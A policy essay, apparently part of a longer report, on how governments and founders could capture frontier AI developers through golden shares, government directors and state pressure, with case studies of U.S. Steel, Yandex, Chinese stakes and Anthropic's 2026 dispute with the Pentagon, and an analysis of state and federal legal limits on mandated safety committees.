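FOCI mitigation is also designed to protect secrets from a contractor's foreign owner. It isn't designed to protect the public from the contractor, and it gives the contractor little protection from the owner. In two cases in GAO's 1996 audit, foreign owners made their American subsidiaries hand over valuable unclassified technology against the wishes of the subsidiaries' officers. One subsidiary then had to compete against its own technology when its parent bid for the same Army contract.

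The system's access controls would suit AI developers best. Model weights resemble classified files in that an inspector can check who has copied them and whether they are on the wrong network. Separate networks, access plans and annual reports of breaches would help. An outside director would find it much harder to judge whether a founder ordered a change to a model for commercial reasons or for his own political ends, and the Pentagon's rules include no guidance on how to do so.

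Inspecting frontier AI developers would be easier than inspecting defense contractors because there are so few of them. The Pentagon's DCSA has 479 people for industrial security, or about one for every 26 facilities. If an AI regulator put 20 inspectors at each of ten developers, it would need only 200. They could visit all year and interview engineers without managers present, which might reveal a passive outside director within months.

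The clause that works best for BAE, which requires outside directors to put national security first, would be the most dangerous one to copy for AI companies. An administration could tell the directors that national security required a model for watching its critics. Their first duty should be to stop anyone, explicitly including the government, from using the models to gain or keep power unlawfully. A court, rather than the Pentagon, should approve the directors, so that officials can't reject every candidate who might refuse their demands.

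## Golden shares and the risk of capture by the state: U.S. Steel and Yandex

The foreign owner of a defense contractor selects the outside directors, and the government only approves them. A golden share can give a government much more power, including its own seat on the board and a veto over the company's decisions. President Trump obtained a golden share in U.S. Steel in June 2025 as a condition of letting Japan's Nippon Steel buy the company.

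### What the U.S. Steel share allows

Nippon Steel agreed to buy U.S. Steel in December 2023 in a deal worth $14.9 billion. President Biden prohibited the purchase in January 2025 after a review by the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of federal agencies that examines foreign purchases for security risks. President Trump ordered a new review and approved the deal after the companies signed a national security agreement. Cooley, Carone and Liu (2025), in *Presidential Action Regarding Nippon Steel Establishes Two New Significant CFIUS Precedents*, write that no president had previously reopened a review that a predecessor had closed. They also think this was the first time CFIUS had required a perpetual golden share.

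The share pays no dividends, and the government can't transfer it. The holder can appoint and remove one director but has no other votes, according to Friedman, McAllister and colleagues (2025), in *Nippon Steel and U. S. Steel Announce Finalized Merger Agreement*. The real power is in the list of decisions that need the government's consent. Newsio's *Trump now wields sweeping veto power over U.S. Steel* (2025), a reprint of a CNBC story, gives end dates for some of them:

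| Decision that needs consent | When the veto ends |
|---|---|
| Closing, idling or selling a production site | 2035, or 2027 for Granite City Works in Illinois |
| Cutting employees' base salaries | 2030 |
| Reducing or delaying $10.8 billion of promised investment | No date listed, but the plan runs to 2028 |
| Moving production or jobs abroad | No date listed |
| Buying an American competitor or supplier | No date listed |
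| Changing the company's name, headquarters or country | No date listed |

The government can also veto "certain decisions" on trade, labor and foreign sourcing. The companies and the government have not published the full agreement, so outsiders can't tell how much the veto covers.

U.S. Steel's charter gives these vetoes to Trump by name. While he is president, the company needs the written consent of "Donald J. Trump or President Trump's Designee." Under any other president, the power passes to the Treasury and Commerce departments, according to Associated Press' *US Steel takeover gives Trump special powers that future presidents won’t have* (2025). The White House replied that the share belongs to whoever is president. Stephen Heifetz, a lawyer who used to serve on CFIUS, told CNBC that the difference may be mostly symbolic, since both departments work for the president.

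### How the government has used it

The first test of the golden share came within three months, when U.S. Steel said in September 2025 that it would stop processing steel slabs at Granite City Works, though it promised not to lay off the roughly 800 workers there or cut their pay. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told the company that Trump would use the share to stop this. On September 19, U.S. Steel said it had found a way to keep supplying the plant. It would not say how or discuss the government's role, according to the Associated Press's *Trump Blocks US Steel Plan to Stop Processing at Plant* (2025).

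The White House said it had got its way "with the threat of the president invoking his golden share authority." There is no public record of a formal request for consent or a written refusal, so a court or Congress would have only the two sides' statements to examine.

U.S. Steel had announced that the government would appoint an "independent" director, but in November Trump (2025) chose David Shapiro, a Commerce Department lawyer, in his *Letter From the President to United States Steel Corporation*. He also designated William Kimmitt, an under secretary at the same department, to exercise the vetoes. Unless Trump decides otherwise, both men keep these roles as long as they work for the government. Shapiro could therefore lose both his job and his board seat if he annoyed the administration by siding with the company.

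In December, U.S. Steel decided to restart an idle blast furnace at Granite City. The Congressional Research Service's *Nippon Steel's Acquisition of U.S. Steel* (2026) notes that Nippon Steel had not publicly considered this investment when it bought the company. Nothing public shows that officials asked for the restart. But the government's veto over closing Granite City lasts until 2027, and a company that can't close a plant has more reason to spend money on it. The same report warns that spending on old equipment may leave less money for newer technology.

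The share also affected U.S. Steel's 2026 contract talks with the United Steelworkers, although nobody reported a veto. Portside's *United Steelworker Talks Test Reach of Trump 'Golden Share' Deal* (2026), reprinted from Bloomberg Law, cites labor experts who said the union began the talks with some job protections it would normally have had to bargain for. But the share doesn't stop the company from moving work to non-union plants in the United States, which was the union's main fear. Alvin Velazquez, a law professor at Indiana University, called the share a "wild card" under a president who doesn't define himself by his support for unions. The two sides reached a tentative agreement in November that included $4.5 billion of investment at unionized sites, according to WPXI's *United Steelworkers reach tentative agreement with US Steel on new contract* (2026).

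The golden share kept the Granite City plant running, as the government wanted, and steelworkers there have good reason to be pleased with it. For an AI developer, the case is worrying because one message from a cabinet secretary was enough to reverse a business decision within weeks.

### Directors appointed by the president

The United States has put government directors on private boards before. In 1862 Congress created the Union Pacific Railroad and gave the government seats on its board. Government directors could not own the railroad's stock, but one of them, Congressman James Brooks, acquired shares in Crédit Mobilier, the construction company through which the railroad's insiders were enriching themselves, and put them in his son-in-law's name. The House censured him in 1873.

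A century later, the Communications Satellite Act of 1962 set up Comsat, a private company that would run America's part of an international satellite network. Congress worried that AT&T, then the dominant telephone company, would control Comsat, so the act divided the 15 board seats among three groups. Telephone and telegraph companies elected six directors, other shareholders elected six, and the president appointed three with the Senate's approval. The president's directors served staggered three-year terms.

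President Johnson's first choices were the chairman of General Motors, the president of the University of California and the head of the country's main labor federation. None of them was likely to take orders from a junior official. But the act didn't say whom they represented or what they should do differently from the other 12 directors. Herman Schwartz, a law professor who studied the arrangement for the Harvard Law Review in 1965, found little to distinguish them from ordinary directors. They owed the same duties to the company and had no separate instructions or staff.

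Comsat's directors were independent of the White House, but they weren't much of a check on the company. Shapiro, at U.S. Steel, has a clear principal and a department's staff behind him, but he can hardly be independent of the president. A public-interest director at an AI company would need a defined job, such as investigating private use of unreleased models, and a source of income that neither the company nor the administration controls.

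### Public stakes in AI companies

In 2026 politicians and executives discussed giving the public a share of AI companies. These plans combine income from the companies' growth with control over what they do, but a law could easily separate the two.

A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders would give the public a 50% voting stake in leading AI companies. A shareholder with half the votes can block any ordinary resolution and needs only one more vote to pass one, so whoever voted the public's shares would usually choose the board. Congress has not passed the bill.

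Owning half the stock wouldn't always give the public half the votes. If SpaceX issued enough ordinary one-vote shares to give the public half its stock, the public would have only about 15% of the votes, and Elon Musk, with his ten-vote shares, would still have more than 70%. A law meant to give the public control would also have to convert his shares to one-vote shares or give the public extra votes.

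OpenAI's proposal is mostly about income. Sam Altman suggested that leading AI companies each give about 5% of their equity to a public fund, according to a Financial Times story summarized in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (Moon, 2026). At OpenAI's March valuation of $852 billion, its 5% would be worth about $43 billion, or roughly $125 for each person in the United States. The talks were very preliminary in July, and a deal would probably need an act of Congress, according to Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor*.

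Trump said in June that the government might take stakes in AI companies, naming OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (Tech Times, *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI*, 2026). Anthropic was staying out of the plan at the time. Trump presented the idea as a way to make Americans rich (Hale, *'It would make 'em rich'*, 2026) and did not settle whether the government would vote its shares.

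| | Share of profits | Control | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| U.S. Steel golden share | None | One director and a list of vetoes | In force since June 2025 |
| Intel stake | 9.9% when acquired | Votes, which the government agreed to cast mostly with the board | In force since August 2025 |
| Sanders's bill | 50% | Votes in proportion | Not enacted |
| OpenAI's idea | About 5% | None announced | No known agreement |
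| Trump's interest | Not specified | Not specified | No known agreement |

Intel shows both the appeal and the danger of a government stake. The U.S. government put $8.9 billion into the chipmaker and became its largest shareholder, according to Fortune (2025). By July 2026, the shares had risen nearly 400%. But two weeks before the deal, Trump had publicly demanded that Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, resign. After Tan met Trump, Intel agreed to the stake and Tan kept his job.

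Even a nonvoting stake could change how the government behaves. Axios pointed out that officials with a stake in OpenAI would have a financial interest in decisions about whether to limit the release of its models. The money is small relative to the federal budget. The problem would be bigger if the shares went into millions of household accounts, one of the options under discussion, because a president who delayed a dangerous model would then be lowering the value of voters' savings.

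Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suspects the companies may want insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own struggle to make a profit. If he is right, a government stake could give each side influence over the other. A tax on profits would raise money without this complication.

### Yandex and the Russian state

Yandex was Russia's largest search engine and one of its few internationally recognized technology companies. Its parent company was Dutch, and most of its investors were foreign. In 2009 it sold a golden share for one euro to Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, which the state controlled. The share let Sberbank veto the sale of more than 25% of Yandex to any single buyer.

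This right was narrow and its purpose was reasonable, since many governments would object if a foreign rival bought their country's main search engine. Sberbank is not known to have used the veto. Yandex went public in New York two years later, so the share evidently didn't worry investors much.

In 2019 a member of parliament proposed limiting foreign ownership of important internet companies to 20%. Yandex's shares fell sharply. That November, the company proposed that Sberbank give up the golden share and that a new Public Interest Foundation hold broader powers in its place. The foundation could block anyone from accumulating 10% or more of Yandex, and it nominated two of the parent company's 12 directors. Those two could veto transfers of important technology or Russians' personal data to foreigners. In some circumstances the foundation could also temporarily replace the head of the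 Russian business. The member of parliament withdrew his bill.

Universities had five of the 11 seats on the foundation's board, nonprofit and business groups had three, and Yandex had three. On paper, this dispersed power better than most American proposals do. But these appointing bodies could offer little resistance to the government, because Russia's leading universities depend on the state for money and permission to operate, and its business groups can't safely oppose the Kremlin.

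After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Russian law punished honest reporting about the war, and Yandex's news page showed users only what approved outlets published. Yandex sold its news business that year to VK, a rival with close links to the state. Yandex co-founder Arkady Volozh stepped down when the European Union sanctioned him, and he later condemned the invasion. In February 2024, Yandex's Dutch parent company agreed to sell the Russian business to a group of managers and Russian investors for 475 billion rubles, about $5.2 billion, and the sale closed in July. Russia required a discount of at least 50% from sellers based in countries it considered unfriendly.

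War, sanctions, censorship law and the forced discount contributed far more to this outcome than the golden share did, and a company with no special share could have faced all of them. But Yandex shows how the scope of such a right can grow. It began as a single veto over a sale and, after Russia threatened a law, grew to include board seats, control over data and a power to replace an executive. The structure was designed to guard against foreigners, so nothing in it protected Yandex from the state.

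### China's 1% stakes

China's government already censors the internet and licenses internet companies, but it has also bought small stakes in some of them. In 2020, a state investor took 1% of a Chinese subsidiary of the social network Weibo. In 2021, another took 1% of a ByteDance subsidiary that holds licenses for some of the company's Chinese apps. Each investor could appoint one of the subsidiary's three directors. The new director at the ByteDance subsidiary, Wu Shugang, had worked for the internet regulator. State investors later took a similar stake in an Alibaba subsidiary.

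A 1% stake brings in almost no income, so money can't be the main purpose. With a director on the board, the government learns about a new product or a change in content policy before the public does. It can object at a meeting, which is easier than punishing the company afterward. Some investors welcomed the stakes because they hoped quiet supervision would replace the sudden crackdowns of 2020 and 2021.

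### How a check becomes a means of control

These cases suggest five ways a government could use a check on an AI developer for its own ends:

- Appointment lets officials put a loyal person in the room where directors discuss releases, customers and the chief executive's future.
- Removal lets them punish a director who protects the company or the public from them.
- A veto lets them refuse an ordinary request, such as a merger, until the company does something unrelated.
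- Information from inside tells them what unreleased models can do and which executives oppose them.
- Threats can achieve most of this without any formal act, as at Granite City.

Suppose an American president holds a golden share in an AI developer, which lets him veto new data centers abroad and appoint one board member. He wants the developer to build a model that identifies protest organizers, but the share gives him no right to demand this. His board member then reports that the company will run short of computing power unless it opens a data center in Norway by spring. The president's staff tell the chief executive that approval for the data center may take a while, and that they would appreciate cooperation on the model. The public would see only what looked like a routine national security review.

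A founder could also agree to the same arrangement in return for this president's help against investors, in which case a check meant to restrain the founder would protect him.

### GPT-5.6 and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The US government pressured AI companies in 2026 without owning golden shares in any of them. OpenAI delayed the wide release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. In early July, the White House was still deciding when OpenAI could release its most powerful models widely. Altman said the process wasn't quite "optimal," but OpenAI complied while discussing a government stake in the company. One investor told Axios that the stake offer looked like a political move to win favor.

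The delay may have been wise. Officials can know about threats that a company can't see, and many safety advocates want a short wait for testing. But Congress had passed no law giving the White House a veto over releases. Without a law that defines the grounds for a delay, it is hard to tell whether a delay is a safety precaution or a bargaining tactic.

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was much more hostile. The military was using Anthropic's models on classified networks under a contract that barred their use for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted to use the models for any lawful purpose. In late February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company a few days to agree. If it refused, he might designate it a supply-chain risk, which would cut it off from military contractors, or use the Defense Production Act to compel its cooperation.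 These threats were hard to reconcile because they implied that the models were both too dangerous to use and too important to do without.

Anthropic refused. On February 27 Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced the designation. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon that night.

Anthropic sued in two courts in March because the government had relied on two different statutes. Later that month, Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, suspended the measures challenged in her court, finding that they were probably illegal retaliation for the company's public criticism. In April, an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend the designation under the other statute while it considered the case. On August 27, six months after Hegseth's announcement, a federal court ruled that the designation had been unlawful retaliation.

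Anthropic could resist because it had other customers, money for lawyers, and directors the government hadn't chosen. A single government director would have had only one vote among seven, and the others could have excluded him from meetings about the lawsuit. But he would already have known how much losing federal business would hurt the company, and perhaps which colleagues were ready to give in. The voting stake in Sanders's bill might have let an administration replace the directors who approved the suit, depending on how the bill treated the founders' special share and the trust's four seats.

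A veto would have been more useful to the Pentagon than a director. The designation was a drastic public act under statutes that judges could interpret, and officials had said openly why they were angry. If the government had withheld consent to a merger instead, Anthropic would have had much less to show a judge.

Pressure can also affect who runs a company. Jensen Huang returned to the leadership of Nvidia in November, and Skai.gr's *Τραμπ* (2026), a Greek news report, described this as a sign of Trump's influence.

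### Don't governments have this leverage already?

Someone who favors a golden share could reply that all of this happened without one. Russia also took control of VKontakte, the social network that later became part of VK, without a golden share. VKontakte's founder, Pavel Durov, said he had refused to give the security services data on Ukrainian protest organizers. By the spring of 2014, he had sold his shares and lost his job, and businessmen close to the Kremlin were in charge. A supporter could argue that if pressure is inevitable, a statute that states what officials may ask for is better than private phone calls.

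The starting point of this argument is right. A company without a golden share is still subject to state influence, and the GPT-5.6 delay would have been easier to judge under a law with published criteria. Some chief executives might also find it easier to refuse an improper request if they could point to a list of what the government was entitled to.

But U.S. Steel has such a list, and the government still got what it wanted through a message from Lutnick. The written right made the informal threat more believable. China kept its licensing and censorship powers after it got its board seats, so the seats gave it an additional channel of influence. A law limiting informal pressure would have to address officials' conduct directly, for example by making it illegal to link a contract or an investigation to the output of a company's models. Congress could pass that law without creating a golden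 share.

### Which safeguards would help?

Cooley and colleagues note that European governments used golden shares less after the European Court of Justice ruled that several were unjustified restrictions on the movement of capital. In 2002, the court rejected France's share in the oil company Elf-Aquitaine, which required a minister's approval for large shareholdings but did not specify the grounds for refusal. On the same day, it upheld Belgium's shares in two gas companies. Belgian ministers could object only to certain decisions about strategic assets, such as pipelines, and only after the company had made them. They had to meet strict deadlines and give formal reasons that a court could review.

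The Belgian rules are a good model for an AI law. A veto could cover the sale of a developer, or of its model weights, to a foreign buyer. It should not cover releases, customers, staff or model outputs. If the government objected to a sale, it would have perhaps 30 days to publish its reasons, with secret details going only to a judge. The sale could go ahead unless the judge agreed with the objection. In the Norwegian example, the president would have no veto over the data center and could not delay consent indefinitely.

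Officials can still seek a favor in exchange for not using a narrow veto, if a founder badly wants to sell. Requiring them to publish their reasons helps, though they can usually find a respectable reason for a decision they made on other grounds. Court review helps more because it lets the company obtain documents and question witnesses, but it is slow. Anthropic won a ruling in six months, and a smaller company might have run out of money or given up by then. US law largely exempts the president's decisions on foreign purchases of US companies from court review, so an AI statute would have to provide for it explicitly.

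Splitting the power to appoint directors works only if the people who share it are independent of one another. In the United States, the leaders of both parties in Congress and a panel of judges could each choose one director. These appointers would be harder to coordinate than the universities on Yandex's foundation. But if courts treated the directors as officers of the government, the president's power to remove officials might defeat the arrangement.

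Fixed terms protect a director from dismissal but may not stop a president from replacing the whole group. With Comsat's three-year terms, any president who served four years could fill all three seats. To limit a one-term president to a single appointment, three directors would need 12-year terms, with one ending every four years. Twelve years is a long time to oversee a technology that changes every few months, so split appointment is the better protection for a small group.

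The simplest safeguard is an expiry date. The government's vetoes over plant closures at U.S. Steel will lapse, but its golden share and board seat have no end date. Congress could make any right the government holds in an AI company expire after five years unless both chambers voted to renew it. Such a rule would have been useful for Yandex's golden share, because the political climate changed greatly after Sberbank acquired it. The rule wouldn't protect a company from the first administration to hold the share.

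None of these safeguards would stop a government willing to ignore its own courts. They would be most useful against officials who want a favor but still fear a judge's order or a scandal. If the goal is only to keep a model out of foreign hands, Congress could avoid much of the problem by banning the sale of weights to foreign governments outright and letting courts enforce the ban, because officials could then no longer approve a sale in return for a favor.

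## California's board laws and the limits on what a state may require

A state could try to require safety committees or public-interest directors without waiting for Congress. California has passed two laws on who must sit on the boards of companies headquartered there, including those incorporated elsewhere. Judges blocked both, but for a reason that would not apply to a safety committee.

### What the two laws required

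SB 826, passed in 2018, required listed companies with headquarters in California to have women on their boards. AB 979, passed in 2020, required directors from "underrepresented communities," which it defined by race, ethnicity, sexual orientation and gender identity. The minimums depended on the size of the board:

| Directors on the board | Women required by the end of 2021 | Directors from underrepresented communities required by the end of 2022 |
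|---|---|---|
| 4 or fewer | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 2 | 2 |
| 6 to 8 | 3 | 2 |
| 9 or more | 3 | 3 |

A company could add seats instead of replacing anyone. The state could fine it $100,000 for a first violation and $300,000 for each later one.

According to the findings in California's *Senate Bill No. 826* (2018), women held 15.5% of the board seats at 446 California companies in June 2017, and 26% of those companies had no women directors. A few years later, only 12 of the state's 750 public companies had no women on their boards, according to Mintz's *California Law Puts More Women in Corporate Board Seats*. The two counts cover different groups of companies, but the change was large. Some of it would probably have happened without the law, because big investors were pressing companies across the country to appoint women.

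California achieved this without fining anyone. A state official testified that SB 826 was essentially voluntary, AP reported. But adding a director is a small change for a company. A founder would lose much more if a safety committee could hold back the company's models, so a law requiring such a committee would need stronger enforcement.

### Why judges blocked them

California lets taxpayers sue to stop illegal state spending even if the law they object to hasn't harmed them. Three taxpayers challenged AB 979 this way in *Crest, et al. v. Padilla*. Judge Terry Green ruled for them in April 2022 because the state constitution protects individuals' right to equal treatment. He wrote that the legislature could not reserve seats for members of certain groups before it had tried to create neutral conditions in which anyone qualified could succeed.

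Judge Maureen Duffy-Lewis struck down SB 826 a month later, after a trial. She found that the state had no compelling interest in remedying general discrimination in society, according to JD Supra. Greenberg Traurig's *Judge Rules That Gender Quotas for Corporate Board Members Violate the California* (2022) reports that she also faulted California for not considering gender-neutral alternatives. A federal judge in the Eastern District of California held in *Alliance for Fair Board Recruitment v. Weber* (2023) that AB 979 also violated the US Constitution because it set a racial quota. California appealed both 2022 rulings, but its Secretary of State still lists the injunctions that bar any spending on the two laws.

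A law requiring a safety committee would distinguish between directors by their jobs and financial ties, not by race or sex. Judges generally uphold that kind of distinction if the legislature had any rational reason for it, and it is easy to defend keeping people with a stake in a model's release off the committee that reviews it.

The federal plaintiff's second argument would apply to a law requiring a safety committee. The Alliance for Fair Board Recruitment's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2021) contends that California can't regulate the number, qualifications or election of directors at another state's corporations. The judge dismissed this claim at a hearing and didn't explain why in his later written order. No court struck down either law under the internal affairs doctrine, but none explained why the doctrine allowed them.

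### Where the internal affairs doctrine comes from

The internal affairs doctrine gives each corporation a single set of rules for relations among its directors, officers and shareholders. Without it, a shareholder vote could be enough to approve a merger under one state's law but not under another's.

That nearly happened in the Delaware Supreme Court's *VantagePoint Venture Partners 1996 v. Examen, Inc.* (2005). Examen was a Delaware corporation that wanted to merge with a subsidiary of Reed Elsevier. VantagePoint, a venture capital firm that opposed the merger, owned 83% of Examen's preferred stock but only about 13.5% of the total vote. Delaware law had all the shareholders vote together, so VantagePoint would lose. Section 2115 of California's Corporations Code gave the preferred stockholders a separate vote, which would let VantagePoint block the deal.

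Section 2115 applies California's rules to an out-of-state corporation if more than half its business is in California and Californians hold more than half its voting shares. Delaware's judges objected that a company could meet this test one year and fail it the next. They held that Delaware's legal tradition and the US Constitution required them to apply Delaware law, and the merger went ahead.

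On the constitutional question, the judges relied on two US Supreme Court decisions. One was *Edgar v. MITE* (1982), which struck down an Illinois law that let a state official block takeover bids, including some for companies incorporated elsewhere. The Court found that the law burdened interstate commerce too heavily. Illinois argued that it was regulating corporations' internal affairs. The Court replied that a shareholder's sale of stock to an outsider is not an internal affair, and that Illinois had no interest in the internal affairs of other states' corporations.

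In *CTS v. Dynamics* (1987) the Supreme Court upheld an Indiana takeover law. Anyone who bought a large block of shares in certain companies could vote those shares only if the other shareholders agreed. The law covered only Indiana corporations, so no company would face conflicting rules from two states.

### A constitutional rule or a custom?

California can override the doctrine with a clear enough statute if it is a custom that courts follow when two states' laws conflict, but not if it is part of the Constitution.

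The Supreme Court has never decided whether a state may add rules for the internal affairs of a corporation chartered in another state. In *MITE* it called the internal affairs doctrine a conflict of laws principle, which suggests a custom. In *CTS* it approved a state's control over its own corporations, but it did not have to decide whether another state could add a rule. Delaware's Supreme Court held in *VantagePoint* that California's section 2115 violates the doctrine, but its judges had an obvious interest in keeping control of companies that pay fees to their state. A California appeals court had reached the opposite result in 1982, when it let section 2115 override a Utah corporation's voting rules, though later California judges doubted that decision. Kirkland & Ellis' *Delaware Supreme Court Holds California Corporate Long-Arm Statute Violates Internal Affairs Doctrine* (2005) advised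 investors that *VantagePoint* had not completely settled the matter.

*National Pork Producers v. Ross* (2023) weakened the constitutional argument. California bans the sale of pork from the offspring of pigs kept in very small pens, and nearly all pork sold there comes from other states. The Supreme Court rejected the producers' argument that the Constitution has a general rule against a state controlling what people do outside its borders. States mainly have to avoid favoring local businesses over outside ones, and a committee law that treated Californian and Delaware corporations alike would meet that test.

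But *Ross* concerned a product rather than who governs a corporation, so it left in place the concern in *CTS* that one company might have to obey two incompatible sets of rules. If California required a San Francisco judge to choose a developer's safety committee and New York required an Albany judge to choose it, no single committee could satisfy both laws.

The internal affairs doctrine is most likely a very strong custom, with a constitutional limit when two states' rules truly conflict. A 2025 ruling by New York's highest court fits this reading. A Barclays shareholder argued that New York statutes displaced the doctrine and allowed a suit against the bank's directors. According to DLA Piper (2025), the court found that the statutes' wording did not displace the doctrine, and it applied English law because Barclays is an English company. The court would have had little reason to examine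 the wording if the Constitution had settled the question.

### If California required a safety committee

Suppose California required every large AI developer headquartered there to have a committee of independent directors that could hold back a model for 90 days, and the full board could not overrule the committee. The law would cover OpenAI and Anthropic, which are Delaware corporations based in San Francisco, but not SpaceX, which is based in Texas. To cover SpaceX, California would need a different test, such as whether the company offers models to Californians.

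Delaware law puts the board in charge of a company unless the charter or a Delaware statute provides otherwise. If OpenAI's committee held back a model against the board's wishes, a shareholder could ask a Delaware judge to declare the hold invalid, and would have a good chance of winning under *VantagePoint*. Because California's attorney general would not be a party to that case, he could still try to fine OpenAI for releasing the model, so the directors would be breaking one state's law whether or not they released it.

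OpenAI could avoid the conflict by writing the committee's powers into its charter, which Delaware allows. California might therefore order companies to amend their charters, but the Delaware judges rejected a similar idea in *VantagePoint*. They quoted the law professor Deborah DeMott, who argued that shareholders' ability to amend a charter doesn't give California the right to make them do it.

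An advisory committee would be much safer legally, because Delaware boards can already create one, but much less useful, because executives could ignore it.

### Regulating the release instead

California has more power over products than over boards. It could prohibit developers from offering a new frontier model to Californians unless an independent committee had approved it. This would resemble the pork law, which affects farms in Iowa by setting conditions for sales in California. The court in *VantagePoint* also acknowledged that the internal affairs doctrine doesn't cover the rights of outsiders, such as people a company injures.

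States already impose governance rules as license conditions. Massachusetts required Wynn Resorts, a Nevada corporation, to keep its chair and chief executive roles separate as a condition of its casino license. An AI developer could object that a casino needs a license to operate, whereas no state licenses AI models. A court might also decide that the condition was really a rule about boards. Manesh (2020) writes that the edges of the doctrine are unavoidably uncertain, and uses SB 826 as an example.

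A simpler law would require outside tests before a model's release without regulating boards. It would be the easiest to defend, but it would do little about an executive who used an unreleased model in private. California could also regulate what people do with unreleased models in offices in the state, much as it regulates laboratory safety, but an executive could avoid that rule by working in another state, such as Texas.

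| What California could require | Main legal risk | How a company could avoid it | Does it cover private use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A committee with power over the board | The internal affairs doctrine | Move its headquarters | Yes |
| A committee's approval before release in California | A court treats it as a rule about boards | Withhold the model from Californians | Only if the law makes it a condition of release |
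| Outside tests before release | Excessive burden on interstate commerce | Withhold the model from Californians | No |
| Rules for work in California offices | Few, if the rules stop at the border | Move the work | Yes, within the state |

The second option is the best for a state. The committee could refuse to approve a release unless it had seen the logs of internal use, which would extend its oversight to unreleased models. A founder who never planned to release a model could still evade that oversight.

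### Moving to another state

A California law that applied to developers with sales or headquarters in the state would still cover a developer that reincorporated elsewhere, though reincorporating might strengthen the company's argument that the law conflicts with its new home state's. A Delaware company could avoid a Delaware law that applied only to Delaware corporations by reincorporating in another state.

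Reincorporating in another state usually requires the approval of the board and a majority of the stock. Elon Musk could meet both conditions at SpaceX, which moved its incorporation from Delaware to Texas in 2024, weeks after a Delaware judge voided his pay package at Tesla. Anthropic's founders have a majority of the general vote, but the trust's directors could block a move if all four of its seats were filled and they voted together. The more control founders have, the more easily they can avoid a strict Delaware law by reincorporating elsewhere.

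Companies might also move their headquarters. Mintz noted that the departures some people feared after SB 826 had not happened, but SB 826 required very little of founders. OpenAI has at least promised California's attorney general that it will stay.

Some European countries used to apply the corporate law of the place where a company had its headquarters, which made it harder to avoid that law by incorporating elsewhere. As Fisch and Solomon explain, the *Centros* decision and later rulings let European companies choose their corporate law by incorporating in another member country. The earlier practice shows that the headquarters approach can work, although American courts would have to abandon a long tradition to adopt it.

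### What Congress could do

The internal affairs doctrine limits states but not Congress. The Constitution lets Congress regulate interstate commerce, and AI developers sell their models in every state. Congress already requires listed companies to have independent audit committees, so it could require safety committees at both listed and private developers.

Congress could also require AI developers to get a federal charter. Senator Elizabeth Warren's Accountable Capitalism Act, first introduced in 2018, would have required companies with more than $1 billion in annual revenue to get one. Employees would have elected at least 40% of the directors, and directors would have had to consider everyone the company affects. Congress did not pass the bill. A similar charter for AI developers would prevent them from escaping its rules by moving to Texas or Nevada.

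Warren's bill would also have let a federal office revoke a company's charter for repeated and serious lawbreaking if a state attorney general asked it to. This power would be dangerous if applied to an AI developer, because an administration could hint at revocation to get a favor. Only a court should be able to revoke an AI developer's charter, and the court should have a plan for who would take custody of the models.

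An agency can't take these steps without authority from Congress. The SEC lost on this ground in 1990, in a case on voting rights, and again in 2024, in a case on Nasdaq's board diversity rules. The Alliance for Fair Board Recruitment also challenged the Nasdaq rules, and won nine to eight in the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court. The majority relied on securities law, not equal protection.

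### Speech, property and private rule-makers

The First Amendment limits Congress as well as the states. A duty to publish reports might regulate speech, though a rule about who can sit on a committee does not. In 2024 another federal appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, blocked part of a California law that made social networks report how they handled hate speech and misinformation. It held that the law probably forced companies to speak about contested political questions. An AI law would be safer from this kind of challenge if it required companies to report facts, such as test results, security incidents and who had access to a model.

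Requiring a developer to hold back a release is legally riskier. Courts haven't settled whether a model's weights or outputs count as speech. If they are speech, a developer could challenge a mandatory hold as a prior restraint, a ban on speech before it is published, which judges rarely allow. The law should tie a hold to what a model can do, such as break into networks, and never to the opinions in its outputs.

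The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for property it takes. A short hold is unlikely to count as a taking. In 2002 the Supreme Court ruled that a 32-month ban on building near Lake Tahoe was not automatically a taking. But if Congress took half of a company's shares, as Senator Bernie Sanders proposes, the company would have a much stronger claim unless courts accepted the transfer as a tax. A founder stripped of extra votes would have a claim somewhere between these two in strength, because he would keep his shares and profits but could argue that control was worth money.

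Congress also can't let private companies regulate their rivals without supervision. In 1936 the Supreme Court struck down a law that let large coal producers set wages and hours for the whole industry. A statute that made every developer follow standards written by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic would face a similar objection unless a public agency approved those standards. A committee that controls only its own company's models is much less likely to face it.

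### When a company becomes part of the government

If the government appointed too many public-interest directors to a company's board, courts could treat the company as part of the government. In *Lebron v. National Railroad Passenger Corporation* (1995), the artist Michael Lebron sued Amtrak for refusing to display his political advertisement at Penn Station in New York. Congress had declared by statute that Amtrak was not a government agency, but the Supreme Court held that it was part of the government for First Amendment purposes. The Court reasoned that Congress had created Amtrak by a special law to pursue public goals and that the government kept permanent power to appoint a majority of its directors.

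A company with one government director out of seven would not meet this test, and neither would Comsat, with three presidential directors out of 15. A developer that Congress created or took over, with a permanent majority of government directors, would probably meet it. The developer might then have to defend its models' refusals in court against claims of government censorship. But the First Amendment would also stop an administration from using its control of the company to punish critics, at least if someone found out and sued.

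### Who can remove the overseers

The Constitution also governs how federal officers get and lose their jobs. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided on June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that the president can remove members of the Federal Trade Commission without giving a reason, overruling a 1935 precedent that had protected such officials. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that the president can probably now remove members of dozens of similar commissions at will. On the same day, the Court preserved the protection for the Federal Reserve's governors, citing the Federal Reserve's "distinct historical tradition," which a new AI commission would lack.

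If Congress created an independent AI regulator, the president could probably dismiss any member who refused to pressure a developer. Congress could require a quorum, or a majority large enough that members of both parties had to agree. If the president then dismissed the opposition's members, the regulator could not act. This would prevent him from using it against a company, but would also leave it unable to stop a founder from capturing the company.

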